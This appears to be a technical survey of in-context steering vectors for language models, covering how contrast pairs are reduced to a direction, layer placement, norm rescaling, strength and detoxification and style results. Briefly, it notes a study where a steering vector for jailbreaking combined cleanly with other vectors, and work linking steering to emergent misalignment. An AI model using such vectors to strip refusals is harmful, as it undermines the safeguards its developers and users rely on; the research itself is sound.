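The mean difference worked much better than the principal direction of the differences. For refusal, Im and Li got an accuracy of 64% whether they added the principal direction or subtracted it, so it had little to do with refusing. When they plotted the hidden states for one behaviour, the desired and undesired texts varied along a line almost perpendicular to the principal direction. The (0, 1) outcome from the example above therefore also occurs in a real model.

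Two things limit what these results imply for in-context vectors. First, Im and Li describe the principal direction as the one with the greatest variance, which fits only the centred version, so the uncentred direction could have done much better. Second, the vectors differed in length. The principal directions had length one and the mean difference kept its natural length, but Im and Li scaled them all by the same multipliers, from 0.5 to 3. If the mean difference was longer than one, it pushed the model harder at every multiplier. That could account for part of the gap in accuracy, but it can't explain the perpendicular line in the plot.

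The mean difference also looked less dominant in free-text answers, which matter more for in-context vectors. GPT-4 rated from 1 to 10 how well each answer showed the behaviour, and Im and Li recorded how much higher the rating was after adding a vector than after subtracting it. The mean difference did best on four behaviours and the classifier direction on three. The classifier direction had the larger average effect, 1.7 points compared with 1.1, mostly because of one very large effect. The principal direction of the differences had almost no effect, between −0.5 and 0.1 points.

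Im and Li also found that, on questions where the model already favoured the answer that shows the behaviour, adding the mean difference lowered that answer's probability for all seven behaviours, by 27 percentage points on average. The classifier direction raised it by about 8 points. They attribute this to the mean difference being the best vector for moving undesired hidden states to desired ones, an aim that doesn't take into account hidden states that are already desired. Adding an in-context vector to every text carries the same risk, since some of the texts will already be polite.

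### One fit for all layers or one for each

So far each difference has been a single list of numbers, but a model produces one list per layer. In Fractional Reasoning, Liu and colleagues join the lists from all the layers end to end before they look for a direction. With 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer, each difference becomes a list of 131,072 numbers. They scale the direction they find to length one, then split it into one part per layer. The alternative is to find a direction separately for each layer.

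The choice between a joint fit and separate fits affects how strongly the vector acts at each layer. Suppose a model has two layers, and every pair produces the same difference, with length 1 at the lower layer and length 3 at the upper one. A joint fit gives a unit vector whose parts have lengths 0.32 and 0.95, which keeps the one-to-three ratio. Separate fits give two vectors of length 1, which no longer show that the texts differed more at the upper layer. The mean difference keeps the original lengths, 1 and 3.

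Neither behaviour is clearly right. A larger difference at some layer may mean that the model represents the property most strongly there, or only that hidden states are longer there, since each layer adds its output to what came before and the totals tend to grow. In the second case, a joint fit would put most of the direction's length into the late layers even though the property is not represented more strongly in them.

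A joint fit does have the advantage of leaving only one choice between $v$ and $-v$ for the whole model. Separate fits for 32 layers leave 32 choices, and if a program sets them inconsistently, some layers will push towards politeness and others towards rudeness. The joint fit also gives each pair the same weight at every layer, whereas separate fits can favour one pair at layer 10 and another at layer 11.

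Published strengths are also hard to compare between the two designs. If a joint vector of length one spreads its length evenly over 32 layers, each layer's part has length $1/\sqrt{32}$, or about 0.18. Separate fits give each layer a vector of length one, so the same nominal strength shifts that layer's activations more than five times as far.

Højer and colleagues fit a separate vector for each layer but add one only at the middle layer. They noticed the problem of size when they compared their two ways of summarising the pairs. An average of hidden states is about as long as a single hidden state, while a principal direction always has length one. They therefore scale the principal direction by an amount that depends on the length of the hidden states it came from.

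### Few pairs and several directions

A principal direction is a weighted sum of the difference vectors, so it lies in the subspace they span. With five pairs, that subspace has at most five dimensions, even if the full space has 4,096. If the property a researcher wants lies mostly outside the subspace, no method of summarising the differences will find it, and the researcher will need new pairs.

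Centring makes this worse because it removes one of those directions. With a single pair, subtracting the mean leaves nothing. With two pairs, it leaves only the direction in which they differ from each other, so the calculation returns whatever distinguishes the two examples, such as their topics. The uncentred direction avoids this problem, and for two similar pairs it lies between their differences.

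With more pairs, a researcher could keep several principal directions. The second scores highest among the directions at right angles to the first, and so on. In the example with (4, 1), (4, 0) and (4, −1), the first direction accounts for 96% of the total score and the second for the other 4%.

Keeping more directions has limited benefit, because adding a fixed amount of each is the same as adding a single vector, their sum. The extra directions are also poorly suited to a fixed shift. If the first direction coincides with the mean difference, every later one is at right angles to the mean, so the pairs don't shift along the later directions on average. Some pairs move one way and some the other, so there is no correct sign to choose.

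Several directions could be useful if the program chose how much of each to add for each input. Kwon and colleagues got better results by computing a new vector for each query, which suggests that this flexibility can help, but a single prepared vector is simpler. The closest direct test used a different kind of vector. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) subtracted a model's hidden states from those of a fine-tuned copy and found that a small set of directions captured much of the steering effect.

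### What papers and libraries compute

There is no standard way to reduce the differences to one direction. The formula in Fractional Reasoning, which Liu and colleagues credit to the original in-context vector paper, does not subtract the mean and fits all the layers together. In the vision-language study, Liu and colleagues instead write a separate direction for each layer. They say they use PCA to remove noise that comes from the particular examples, but averaging would also reduce it.

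They also reduce the differences to one direction for images. For each of several images, they hide random patches in 50 different ways, average the resulting hidden states and subtract the intact image's hidden states. The principal direction of these differences is meant to keep the effect of averaging and drop what is specific to one image. Here they compute a direction for each image position at each layer.

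Even if a paper's formula omits centring, its code may still subtract the mean, because standard PCA routines do so automatically. The vectors' behaviour is some evidence that the mean was left in. Fractional Reasoning uses the same two opposite instructions in every pair, so most of their effect should be in the mean. A centred calculation would keep mainly the variation between mathematics problems. A vector based on that variation would be unlikely to switch the model between careful working and a bare answer, as the vectors in the published examples do.

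The Python library steering-vectors, documented in *Advanced usage*, averages the differences by default and offers PCA as an option, with a warning that the PCA vector always has length one. The library repeng, which applies the approach of Zou and colleagues, instead runs a one-component PCA at each layer.

| Source | Summary of the differences | Fit | Length of the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, Fractional Reasoning | Principal direction, mean left in | All layers together | One in total |
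| Liu and colleagues, vision-language | Principal direction, centring not specified | Each layer | Not specified |
| Højer and colleagues | Mean difference or principal direction | Each layer | Principal direction stretched to suit the hidden states |
| Im and Li | Mean difference and centred principal direction, compared | One layer | Natural for the mean, one for the principal direction |
| steering-vectors | Mean difference by default | Each layer | Natural by default, one with PCA |
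| repeng | Centred principal direction, according to bamdad | Each layer | Not specified |

The same method can return different vectors when run twice on identical pairs. According to bamdad, this happens in repeng when hidden states have more than 500 numbers, because the default settings then select a faster, randomised way of computing the principal direction, without a fixed random seed. The difference is too small to notice for strong concepts, but for weak or abstract ones the similarity between runs fell to between 0.52 and 0.90. Requesting the exact calculation removes this variation.

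## Adding the vector at every layer and setting its strength

To steer a model with an in-context vector, the researcher adds the vector to the model's hidden states as it runs. The effect depends on how long the vector is compared with the hidden states and on how many layers receive it. Adding too little has no noticeable effect, while adding too much makes the model repeat itself.

### The update for one token at one layer

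Let $h_{t,\ell}$ be the hidden state of token $t$ at layer $\ell$, $v_\ell$ that layer's part of the vector and $\alpha$ the strength. The new hidden state is

$$\tilde h_{t,\ell} = \left(h_{t,\ell} + \alpha v_\ell\right)\frac{\|h_{t,\ell}\|}{\|h_{t,\ell} + \alpha v_\ell\|}$$

The fraction is the norm rescaling that Liu and colleagues use in Fractional Reasoning to return the changed state to its original length.

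For example, if the hidden state is (3, 4), which has length 5, the vector is (1, 0) and the strength is 2, the addition gives (5, 4), which has a length of about 6.40. Rescaling it to the original length of 5 gives about (3.90, 3.12), a state turned about 14 degrees towards the vector.

The second number fell from 4 to 3.12 even though the vector has a zero there. Because the length is fixed, increasing the taught property in a state shrinks everything else in it. At a strength of 20, the result would be about (4.93, 0.86).

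The same strength also turns different states by different amounts. In this example, a state of (30, 40) would turn by less than 2 degrees, because it is ten times as long as (3, 4). The lengths of hidden states vary considerably between layers and between model families, so *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) sets the strength as a fraction of each state's own length. A push of 0.4 times the length would turn both (3, 4) and (30, 40) by 14 degrees.

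Liu and colleagues rescale differently when they steer a model to reflect on its own solution. There the vector is the hidden state $h'$ from a run with a reflection prompt, and they divide the sum by $1+\alpha$:

$$\frac{h + \alpha h'}{1+\alpha}$$

This is a weighted average of the two states. At a strength of 1 they count equally, and at higher strengths the result approaches the state from the prompted run.

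### How the change carries upwards

Each layer adds its output to the hidden state it receives, so a vector added at layer 10 remains in the sum at layer 11 and above unless a later layer's output cancels it. The later layers also compute different outputs because their input has changed. Since the researcher shifts the hidden state of every token, the attention heads in later layers use shifted states from the whole text, including the words the model has just generated.

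Rescaling keeps the state's length constant, but the changes in its direction still add up across layers. If the state in the example passed through three layers that added nothing of their own, the three updates would turn it by about 14, 11 and 8 degrees, or 33 degrees in total.

Adding the vector at every layer also adds some of the same difference more than once. When the model processes a contrast pair, the difference at layer 20 includes whatever difference arose at layer 10 and carried upwards. A lower strength can compensate for the overall excess, but not for an imbalance between layers.

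Adding the vector takes little extra computation. For each token at each layer of Llama 2 7B, the program adds and rescales 4,096 numbers, while the layer uses about 200 million weights. *GRAINS* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the same update slows generation, with vectors made differently. The researchers found the tokens that most affected a model's preference for a good answer over a bad one, masked them, and recorded how the hidden states changed. Adding the resulting vectors at every layer reduced the tokens generated per second by about 3.6%.

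Kwon and colleagues found that a query took ten times as long with about thirty demonstrations in the prompt. They measured this on text classification, where answers are short and processing the prompt takes most of the time. The vector's speed advantage would be smaller for long answers or for prompts with only a few examples.

### One layer, several layers or all of them

Brumley and colleagues tested whether in-context vectors need to be added at every layer. Steering was less effective when they added the vectors at only the middle one, two or four layers. They note that this agrees with the original paper.

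Function vectors are usually added at layer 11 of 32 in Llama 2 7B. Brumley and colleagues tried adding them at the middle layer, the two or four middle layers, and all the layers. Accuracy on mapping tasks fell each time, and the decline was significant when they used several layers. With more than two layers, the text also became less fluent. But some of the new locations improved results on behavioural tasks.

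The total size of the push may explain part of both results. An in-context vector added at one layer instead of 32 pushes the model far less overall, and Brumley and colleagues don't mention raising the strength to compensate. A function vector added at four layers may push the model too far, because the full vector is added four times. Brumley and colleagues couldn't easily correct for this by scaling the vector down, because they got incoherent text when they tried varying the strength of function vectors.

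Nguyen and colleagues gave single-layer steering a more favourable test by searching for the best layer. They ran Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and its vision-language counterpart on SPA-VL, which compares preferred and dispreferred answers about images. Scores are percentages, and higher is better.

| Where the vector is added | TruthfulQA | SPA-VL |
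|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 51.4 | 53.2 |
| All layers, last prompt token only | 53.9 | 54.3 |
| Best single layer, all tokens | 59.0 | 59.0 |
| All layers, all tokens | 59.9 | 58.9 |

Adding the vector at the best single layer worked about as well as adding it at every layer, which makes sense if a change at one layer carries into the rest. Using every layer still avoids the search for the best one. The choice of tokens mattered more than the choice of layers. Most of the gain disappeared when Nguyen and colleagues added the vector only at the end of the prompt, which directly changes the prediction of the first new word but not of the words after it.

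These vectors aren't in-context vectors, so the result doesn't contradict Brumley and colleagues. But it suggests that their in-context vectors might have done better at one layer with a search for the best layer and strength. Many other methods use a single layer. *SEAL* (2025), which steers models away from unnecessary reflection during reasoning, worked best at middle to late layers.

### Tests of norm rescaling

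Nguyen and colleagues also tested their method without the rescaling. Accuracy fell from 74.3% to 70.7% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, and from 58.1% to 50.0% on MMMU, a similar collection with images. Neither test is related to the property the vector is meant to change, so the losses are damage to the model's general abilities. They presumably kept the strength they had chosen with rescaling, and a lower one might have done less harm.

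In the same study, in-context vectors lowered MMLU accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points on the two models tested. Contrastive activation addition, which adds a mean difference without rescaling, lowered it by 17.8 points on Llama-3.1-8B and 11.7 on Qwen2.5-7B. Rescaling may explain some of the difference, but the two methods also use different vectors and add them in different places.

In a more controlled experiment, *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) added mean differences to one layer, three-quarters of the way up, in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. With a fixed strength, rescaling to the original length made little difference to the results.

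The number of layers could explain the disagreement. Most current models bring each hidden state to a standard scale before a layer's components process it, so a single change in length has a limited effect. If the program adds a vector at every layer without rescaling, the extra length can accumulate, and each later layer's own output becomes a smaller share of the hidden state. Aparin and Gaintseva tested only one layer, so they couldn't have seen this accumulation.

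Their results do support the idea behind rescaling, that the direction of a hidden state matters more than its length. They trained simple classifiers to detect truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Classifiers given only the direction did about as well as those given the full state, while those given only the length were close to chance.

At high strengths, however, restoring each hidden state to exactly its original length was harmful. In another experiment, Aparin and Gaintseva rotated each hidden state until it had a chosen cosine similarity with the vector, then varied its length. At a similarity of 0.7, making the state 20% longer than the original lowered perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, by a factor of about 1.8. Scores on the steering tasks changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points.

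They suggest that a strongly steered state of fixed length has too little room for other information. The arithmetic is consistent with this. If a state starts at a right angle to the vector and ends with a similarity of 0.7 to it at the same length, everything else in the state shrinks to 71% of its original size. Making the state 20% longer brings this back to 86%. They didn't try a larger increase, so an even longer state might have done better.

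Rescaling therefore looks like a sensible default for in-context vectors at moderate strengths. The experiment with longer states added a vector at only one layer, so it is unclear whether letting the states grow somewhat would help when the vector is added at every layer.

### Why too much strength produces repetition

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed a simplified model in which the vector, a mean difference, acts just before the scoring of next words. For each word $z$, let $M(z)$ be its average log-probability after texts that show the desired property, minus its average after texts that don't. If $p(z)$ is the word's probability without steering, their assumptions give

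$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p(z')\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}$$

Suppose a model is completing "Your plan is" and can choose from only three words. The table uses invented values of $M$ to show how their probabilities change.

| Word | $M$ | No steering | Strength 1 | Strength 2 | Strength 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bad | −1 | 60% | 12% | 1% | 0% |
| fine | 1 | 30% | 46% | 29% | 5% |
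| wonderful | 2 | 10% | 42% | 70% | 95% |

The probability of "fine" rises and then falls. A word gains probability while its $M$ is above the average for all words, weighted by their current probabilities. Raising the strength also raises that average, until it exceeds the $M$ of every word except the one with the highest $M$. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most words follow this pattern. Words associated with the desired property peak later, so there is a useful range of strengths in which they are favoured and several words remain likely.

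Beyond that range, the model keeps producing the words with the highest $M$. These words are the same whatever the current text, because $M$ doesn't depend on it, so the output becomes repetitive. Brumley and colleagues measure repetition with generation entropy, which is based on how varied the two-word and three-word sequences in a text are. It falls when the same phrases recur.

The simplified model is unrealistic in some ways, such as assigning each word to exactly one concept, but Taimeskhanov and colleagues confirmed their predictions on eleven language models. A similar argument applies to vectors added at lower layers. As $\alpha$ grows, the direction of $h + \alpha v$ approaches that of $v$ for every token. The upper layers then receive almost the same direction at every position. Rescaling doesn't prevent this because it changes only the length.

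### Choosing the strength

The analysis also shows why one strength can't suit every input. A word's probability peaks at a strength that depends on the other words' relative probabilities before steering, and these vary from text to text.

Brumley and colleagues found that the best strength also varies between tasks. They couldn't find one strength that steered strongly on every task without harming fluency, so they searched for the best one for each task. Low strengths often had no noticeable effect, and the highest strength a model could tolerate differed widely between tasks.

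Bas and Novak observed the same trade-off across 50 behaviours, from punctuation habits to personality traits, in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025). They added mean differences at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, at strengths from 1 to 20, and had GPT-4.1 score the answers. As the strength increased, the target trait became more evident, peaked at low to moderate strengths, then faded. Coherence and relevance fell steadily from the start, approaching zero at high strengths.

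A few traits, mostly related to formatting or style, benefited from stronger steering, while personality traits peaked at lower strengths. In one case, a vegan persona, vectors made from more examples also worked at higher strengths, possibly because they contained less accidental variation.

The strength also doesn't transfer reliably between models. On TruthfulQA, Nguyen and colleagues got their best accuracy at a strength of 6 with Llama-3.1-8B and 10 with Qwen2.5-7B. Fractional Reasoning uses strengths of at most 0.15. The numbers aren't comparable because they multiply vectors of different lengths.

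*SEAL* is a partial exception. A strength of 1.0 worked consistently across its tasks, but they all involved reasoning, so the vector had to change the model's behaviour in much the same way for each.

Liu and colleagues generate answers at 20 strengths and take a majority vote, because they think the best strength depends too much on the problem to identify in advance. On three mathematics and science benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 56.0% accuracy with this method, compared with 52.6% for a vote among unsteered answers. For Qwen-2.5-7B, accuracy rose from 67.8% to 71.6%. Some of the gain could come from steering itself rather than from varying the strength. A comparison with a vote among answers at the best single strength would have separated the two effects.

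Voting suits problems with a definite answer, but it doesn't help with a polite rewrite, where the user wants one text and no two versions are likely to match.

### Strengths that adapt to the input

A fixed strength pushes every token equally, even in texts that are already polite. Norm rescaling slightly reduces the effect on states that already point close to the vector's direction. In the earlier example, a state of (4.8, 1.4) would turn by about 5 degrees instead of 14. More recent methods deliberately vary the strength.

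Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, train a small classifier at each layer to distinguish undesired texts from neutral ones. For a hidden state $h$, it gives a probability $g(h)$ between 0 and 1. For a method that adds a vector, their update reduces to

$$h + g(h)\,\alpha v$$

A token that the classifier scores as toxic gets nearly the full steering strength, and a neutral one gets almost none. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues trained the classifiers on 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences, averaging the hidden states of the tokens in each sentence.

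They compared fixed and adaptive strengths for several methods, including contrastive activation addition. For each version, they chose the overall strength that gave the least toxicity while raising perplexity by at most 5% and lowering MMLU accuracy by at most 3%. The table shows how toxic the output was on prompts designed to provoke toxicity.

| Model | No steering | Fixed strength | Adaptive strength |
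|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (1.5B) | 25.5% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 18.5% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 29.4% | 14.2% | 9.8% |

The researchers also steered a model away from mentioning bananas, as a harmless substitute for toxicity. When given the opening of a fairy tale with no bananas in it, the model began writing about computer code if the steering strength was fixed, but continued the story if the strength was adaptive.

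The classifiers learn from unsteered hidden states, but during steering each layer receives states that the layers below have already changed. This may be a weakness, but Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues also trained a version on steered states and it did about as well overall, so the mismatch seems to matter little in practice. In-context vectors have a similar mismatch, but these experiments didn't include them.

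The classifiers can still be wrong about texts unlike their training examples. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) reduces or switches off steering when a prompt has little in common with the contrast pairs. Separately, it reduces the strength for states already aligned with the desired behaviour. *Adaptive Task Vectors for Large Language Models* (2025) generates a new vector for every query.

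### Adding two vectors at once

To teach two properties together, such as politeness and brevity, a researcher can add both vectors:

$$h + \alpha_1 v_1 + \alpha_2 v_2$$

Whether two steering vectors interfere depends partly on the angle between them. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ have length one and cosine similarity $c$, adding them with strengths $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ produces a total shift of $\alpha_1 + c\,\alpha_2$ along $v_1$. When the vectors are at a right angle, $c$ is zero, so adding the second doesn't change the shift along the first.

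*ORBIT* (2026) reports similarities far from zero between vectors that control tone. At layer 14, the similarity was −0.45 between the vectors for concise and expert writing, and 0.46 between those for casual and empathetic writing. If each vector had length one and a strength of 1, the sum of the first pair would extend only 0.55 along each vector, and the sum of the second would extend 1.46. Strengths tuned separately would therefore produce too little of both properties with the first pair and possibly too much with the second. Vectors also differed in length in *ORBIT*, and the longest vector was not the same at every layer, so different properties can dominate the sum at different layers.

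*Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) gives a more favorable account of adding vectors, provided that each one has a suitable layer and strength. Its tests on four models covered output language, conciseness and jailbreaking (getting a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse). The language and jailbreaking vectors were nearly at right angles and combined well. The language and conciseness vectors combined less reliably at later layers, where they were more similar.

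In-context vectors are added at every layer, so a researcher who combines two of them can't choose a separate layer for each property. Both vectors are added even at the layers where their directions are most similar. Because the hidden state is then rescaled to its original norm, adding one vector also slightly weakens the effect of the other, even when the two are at right angles.

One remedy is to remove the overlap before adding the vectors. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) includes this among four ways of combining them. For a first vector of length one, it replaces the second with

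$$v_2 - (v_2 \cdot v_1)\,v_1$$

With $v_1 = (1, 0)$ and $v_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, this leaves $(0, 0.8)$, which has no component along $v_1$. But the second property may need the removed part. For example, polite and formal texts probably share some wording, so a formality vector without that shared part could produce less formal text. The result also depends on the order of the vectors, because only the second one is changed.

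## Results on detoxification, style and other changes of behaviour

In-context vectors make a model's output safer or more positive much more often than function vectors do. The measured improvement depends on how researchers define success, because in-context vectors can also make the text repetitive, shorter or less faithful to the original.

### The comparison with function vectors

Earlier papers had tested the two kinds of vector on different tasks, so Brumley and colleagues tested both on the same set. The set includes mapping tasks, such as naming capitals, and two behavioural tasks. In detoxification, the model receives a toxic sentence and should produce safe text. In sentiment transfer, it receives a negative review and should continue with something positive.

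Most of the experiments used Llama 2-Chat 7B. For detoxification, Brumley and colleagues also used the pretrained Llama 2 7B, which has not been trained as an assistant. The toxic sentences came from ParaDetox, which *AMEND* (2026) describes as a dataset of over 10,000 toxic English sentences with neutral versions written by humans. Brumley and colleagues kept the sentences that GPT-4 graded as most toxic and replaced the human rewrites with GPT-4's.

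A safety classifier from ParlAI, a software platform for dialogue research, scored the detoxified outputs. An output failed only if the classifier gave it a probability above 90% of being unsafe, so a sentence at 85% counted as a success. For sentiment transfer, an output succeeded only if the SiEBERT classifier labelled it positive.

The original paper added the instruction "Paraphrase:" to each input. Brumley and colleagues left it out to see the vector's effect without help from the prompt. The model receives the toxic sentence after "Q:" and generates a response after "A:", with no instruction to rewrite the sentence. The response might agree with the sentence, argue with it or change the subject. The score measures whether the response is safe, which is easier to achieve than a polite sentence with the same meaning.

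Brumley and colleagues also tuned in-context vectors more than function vectors. They tried a range of strengths and numbers of pairs for in-context vectors and reported the best vector for each task, but used only one strength and one layer for function vectors. In a separate experiment, moving the function vector to the middle layer raised its average performance on the behavioural tasks by 10.36%, and adding it at two middle layers raised the average by up to 21.36%. The main comparison therefore understates how well function vectors can perform on these tasks, though probably not by enough to change the ranking.

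### High scores and repetitive text

The most detailed figures come from an appendix and are for in-context vectors made from question-and-answer pairs. In the table, "different words" is the number of distinct words in the output as a percentage of all its words.

| Task and measure | No steering | Function vector | In-context vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxification, outputs judged safe | 67.2% | 40.5% | 96.2% |
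| Detoxification, generation entropy | 3.49 | 3.06 | 2.74 |
| Detoxification, different words | 83.2% | 82.1% | 47.4% |
| Sentiment transfer, outputs judged positive | 23.8% | 15.4% | 86.5% |
| Sentiment transfer, generation entropy | 3.52 | 3.45 | 2.37 |
| Sentiment transfer, different words | 97.2% | 96.9% | 75.8% |

The column headings list the pretrained Llama 2 7B as the model for detoxification and the chat version for sentiment transfer, although the caption mentions Pythia 6.9B. The function vector's detoxification score varied by ±33.1 percentage points, so its apparent harm to detoxification may be chance. Its sentiment score varied by only ±1.6 points, so the harm there is more consistent. The in-context vectors' scores varied by ±0.7 points on detoxification and ±4.1 on sentiment.

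The large gains came with a large loss of fluency. Generation entropy is a weighted average of the entropies of two-word and three-word sequences. If $p_i$ is the share of a text's sequences that are sequence $i$, the entropy is

$$-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A text with 16 word pairs, all different, has a word-pair entropy of 4, while one that cycles evenly through two pairs has an entropy of 1. A text with only eight word pairs can't exceed 3 even if it never repeats itself, so a fall in entropy could just mean that the model wrote less. The share of different words helps to distinguish repetition from shorter output, since shorter texts usually have a higher share. In detoxification it fell from 83.2% to 47.4%, so the steered model was repeating itself.

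The success rates also exclude the worst outputs. Brumley and colleagues scored an output only if its generation entropy was above 2.0, and they considered a vector only if at least 60% of its outputs passed this test. If exactly 60% had passed and the rest counted as failures, the detoxification rate would be 57.7% of all outputs, below the unsteered model's 67.2%. The sentiment transfer rate would be 51.9%, still more than twice the unsteered rate. The true figures are probably higher than these worst cases, but whether steering improved detoxification depends on how many outputs they excluded.

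Only one of the sample outputs that Brumley and colleagues print passes the entropy test. The input is a customer's complaint about high prices, clueless staff and terrible service at a car rental firm, and the steered model outputs "great deals, friendly and knowledgeable staff, highly recommended!" This contradicts the customer, but sentiment transfer requires such a change.

Brumley and colleagues used plain pairs for their main results on behavioural tasks, which they present as charts without exact percentages in the text. In-context vectors again did better than function vectors on both tasks, and the function vectors again pushed sentiment in the wrong direction. These in-context vectors steered less strongly than those from question-and-answer pairs, but the best one for each task usually had only a minor effect on fluency.

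The effect on sentiment depended heavily on which pairs went into the vector, so the main results show what the method can achieve after a search in which a classifier grades the attempts. A user who writes a handful of pairs and tries one strength may get a much weaker effect.

### What a toxicity classifier misses

A detoxified sentence should be inoffensive, readable and close in meaning to the original. A toxicity classifier tests only whether it is inoffensive. The following invented outputs for "Shut up, your plan is garbage" would probably all pass.

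| Output | Readable | Keeps the criticism |
|---|---|---|
| I don't think your plan will work. | Yes | Yes |
| Your plan is wonderful. | Yes | No |
| I can't help with that request. | Yes | No |
| A: A: A: A: | No | No |

Models sometimes refuse to rewrite offensive text. *LLM in the Loop* (2025), which describes how a dataset of hate speech and harmless rewrites was made, reports that GPT-4o-mini initially refused to rewrite 4,103 texts because of their content. Counting such refusals as safe outputs would add thousands of successes in cases where the model had rewritten nothing.

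*LLM in the Loop* scores style, content preservation and fluency separately. It also includes a baseline that copies the input unchanged, which preserves all of the content but removes none of the toxicity. A method therefore has to do well on both content preservation and detoxification.

Some toxic inputs cannot be detoxified without losing their meaning, and *AMEND* cites earlier work on identifying them. The criticism in "Your plan is garbage" can be expressed politely, but a safe version of a message that is only an insult must have a different meaning. A method that keeps the meaning of every input would therefore leave some of them toxic.

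An average toxicity score can also hide failures on particular kinds of toxicity. *DAPI* (2025) reports that existing methods that use a single steering vector do poorly on certain categories, because the classifier that supplies the vector was trained on an imbalanced dataset. It instead chooses among separate vectors for different categories. Imbalanced contrast pairs could cause the same problem. If 45 of 50 pairs remove swear words and five remove prejudice, the principal direction will mostly reflect swearing.

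### Detoxification with a check on wording

In *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, Chytas and Singh (2026) re-ran in-context vectors on ParaDetox and compared four ways of making Llama 2 7B less toxic. They measured both toxicity and wording. For wording they used ROUGE, which counts the words or word sequences that an output shares with a comparison text.

| Method | Toxicity (lower is better) | ROUGE (higher is better) |
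|---|---|---|
| No steering | 71.60 | 73.15 |
| Examples in the prompt | 66.81 | 74.19 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 49.94 | 57.32 |
| In-context vector | 39.54 | 65.97 |
| Chytas and Singh's method | 37.66 | 61.27 |

LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small number of extra weights. Chytas and Singh's method averages the hidden states of toxic texts at layer 16 and subtracts that average from each token's state, so it doesn't need polite versions of those texts.

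The in-context vector reduced toxicity by about 45%, while examples in the prompt reduced it by 7%, so the vector is more than a faster substitute for the prompt on this task. The steered model scored about seven ROUGE points lower than the unsteered model, but part of that loss is unavoidable because removing an insult changes the wording. Reporting ROUGE makes the result more informative than Brumley and colleagues' success rate, since a model that wrote "A:" over and over would get a very low ROUGE score.

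Chytas and Singh's method, which does not need paired texts, has slightly lower toxicity than the in-context vector, but its ROUGE is 4.7 points lower. Neither method is better on both measures, although Chytas and Singh conclude that giving up paired texts does not reduce performance.

ROUGE is still a weak test of meaning. In one of the paper's examples, a sentence that praises Nicaraguan coffee with a swear word becomes "I can confirm that the coffee from Nicaragua is excellent", which keeps the meaning but changes most of the words. In another, an oath followed by "i need change" becomes "I need to change my life", which keeps the main words but adds a reference to the speaker's life. All four toxic sentences printed in the paper are casual swearing, and deleting a word or two would remove most of the toxicity. Good scores on such sentences don't show that a vector can handle contempt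 or prejudice in clean language.

*Causal-Steer* (Wang, Yao and Chen, 2026) tested detoxification by having Llama 2-Chat 7B continue the openings of texts and scoring the continuations with Perspective, an online toxicity classifier. The paper didn't test in-context vectors. The closest method in its table is activation addition, which uses the difference between a single pair of prompts. On openings chosen for their toxicity, activation addition lowered the toxicity score only from 0.181 to 0.162 and raised perplexity from 13.7 to 34.1, so the text became much less natural.

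Their own method lowered the score to 0.061 with a perplexity of 13.0. It fine-tunes a small add-on to the model on texts in one style, runs the same text with and without the add-on, and builds the vector from the differences between the activations. Because the text is identical in both runs, the vector can't pick up differences in content, as it does with imperfect pairs. The comparison shows that adding a vector can reduce toxicity without damaging fluency, though training the add-on takes more work than writing pairs. The model continues a text rather than rewriting one, so there is no original meaning to preserve.

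### Formality

Tests of formality often measure more directly whether a rewrite keeps the original meaning. *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer* (2025) has models rewrite sentences from GYAFC, a standard collection of formal and informal sentences, in both directions. It scores style with a formality classifier and meaning with a separate measure, MIS, so a fluent sentence on another topic doesn't count as a success.

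*Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (2026) uses part of the same collection to test when one vector is enough, comparing a single steering vector for the whole style with a method that treats several aspects of style separately. The second method's advantage was smaller on formality than on the styles of individual authors. On formality, it outperformed the prompting baselines and matched a model trained specifically for the task. The single vector was not an in-context vector, but the result fits the general idea behind in-context vectors. A single direction can capture formality fairly well because it is one coarse property, whereas an author's style combines several properties.

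Wang and colleagues tested formality by having models answer ordinary questions. GPT-4.1 rated the answers from 1 to 10 for formality, fluency and relevance, and a separate classifier estimated the probability that each answer was formal. They included the two methods most similar to in-context vectors, one based on the mean difference and the other on the principal direction. For both, they averaged hidden states over tokens instead of using only the last token's.

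| Method and target style | Formality | Fluency | Relevance | Probability of formal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, formal | 6.83 | 6.25 | 9.05 | 0.91 |
| Principal direction, formal | 6.38 | 8.47 | 9.79 | 0.96 |
| Causal-Steer, formal | 8.61 | 8.66 | 9.84 | 0.98 |
| Mean difference, informal | 2.30 | 8.08 | 9.28 | 0.32 |
| Principal direction, informal | 2.80 | 6.68 | 8.90 | 0.72 |
| Causal-Steer, informal | 2.22 | 7.73 | 9.38 | 0.20 |

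Both related methods could make answers more or less formal, with some loss of fluency in one direction. The table doesn't include an unsteered model, so the size of each change is unclear. GPT-4.1 rated the principal direction's informal answers 2.80 out of 10 for formality, but the classifier gave them a 72% probability of being formal. Judged by the classifier alone, steering towards informality would have appeared to fail. The relevance scores indicate that the answers addressed the questions, but they don't measure whether steering changed the factual content.

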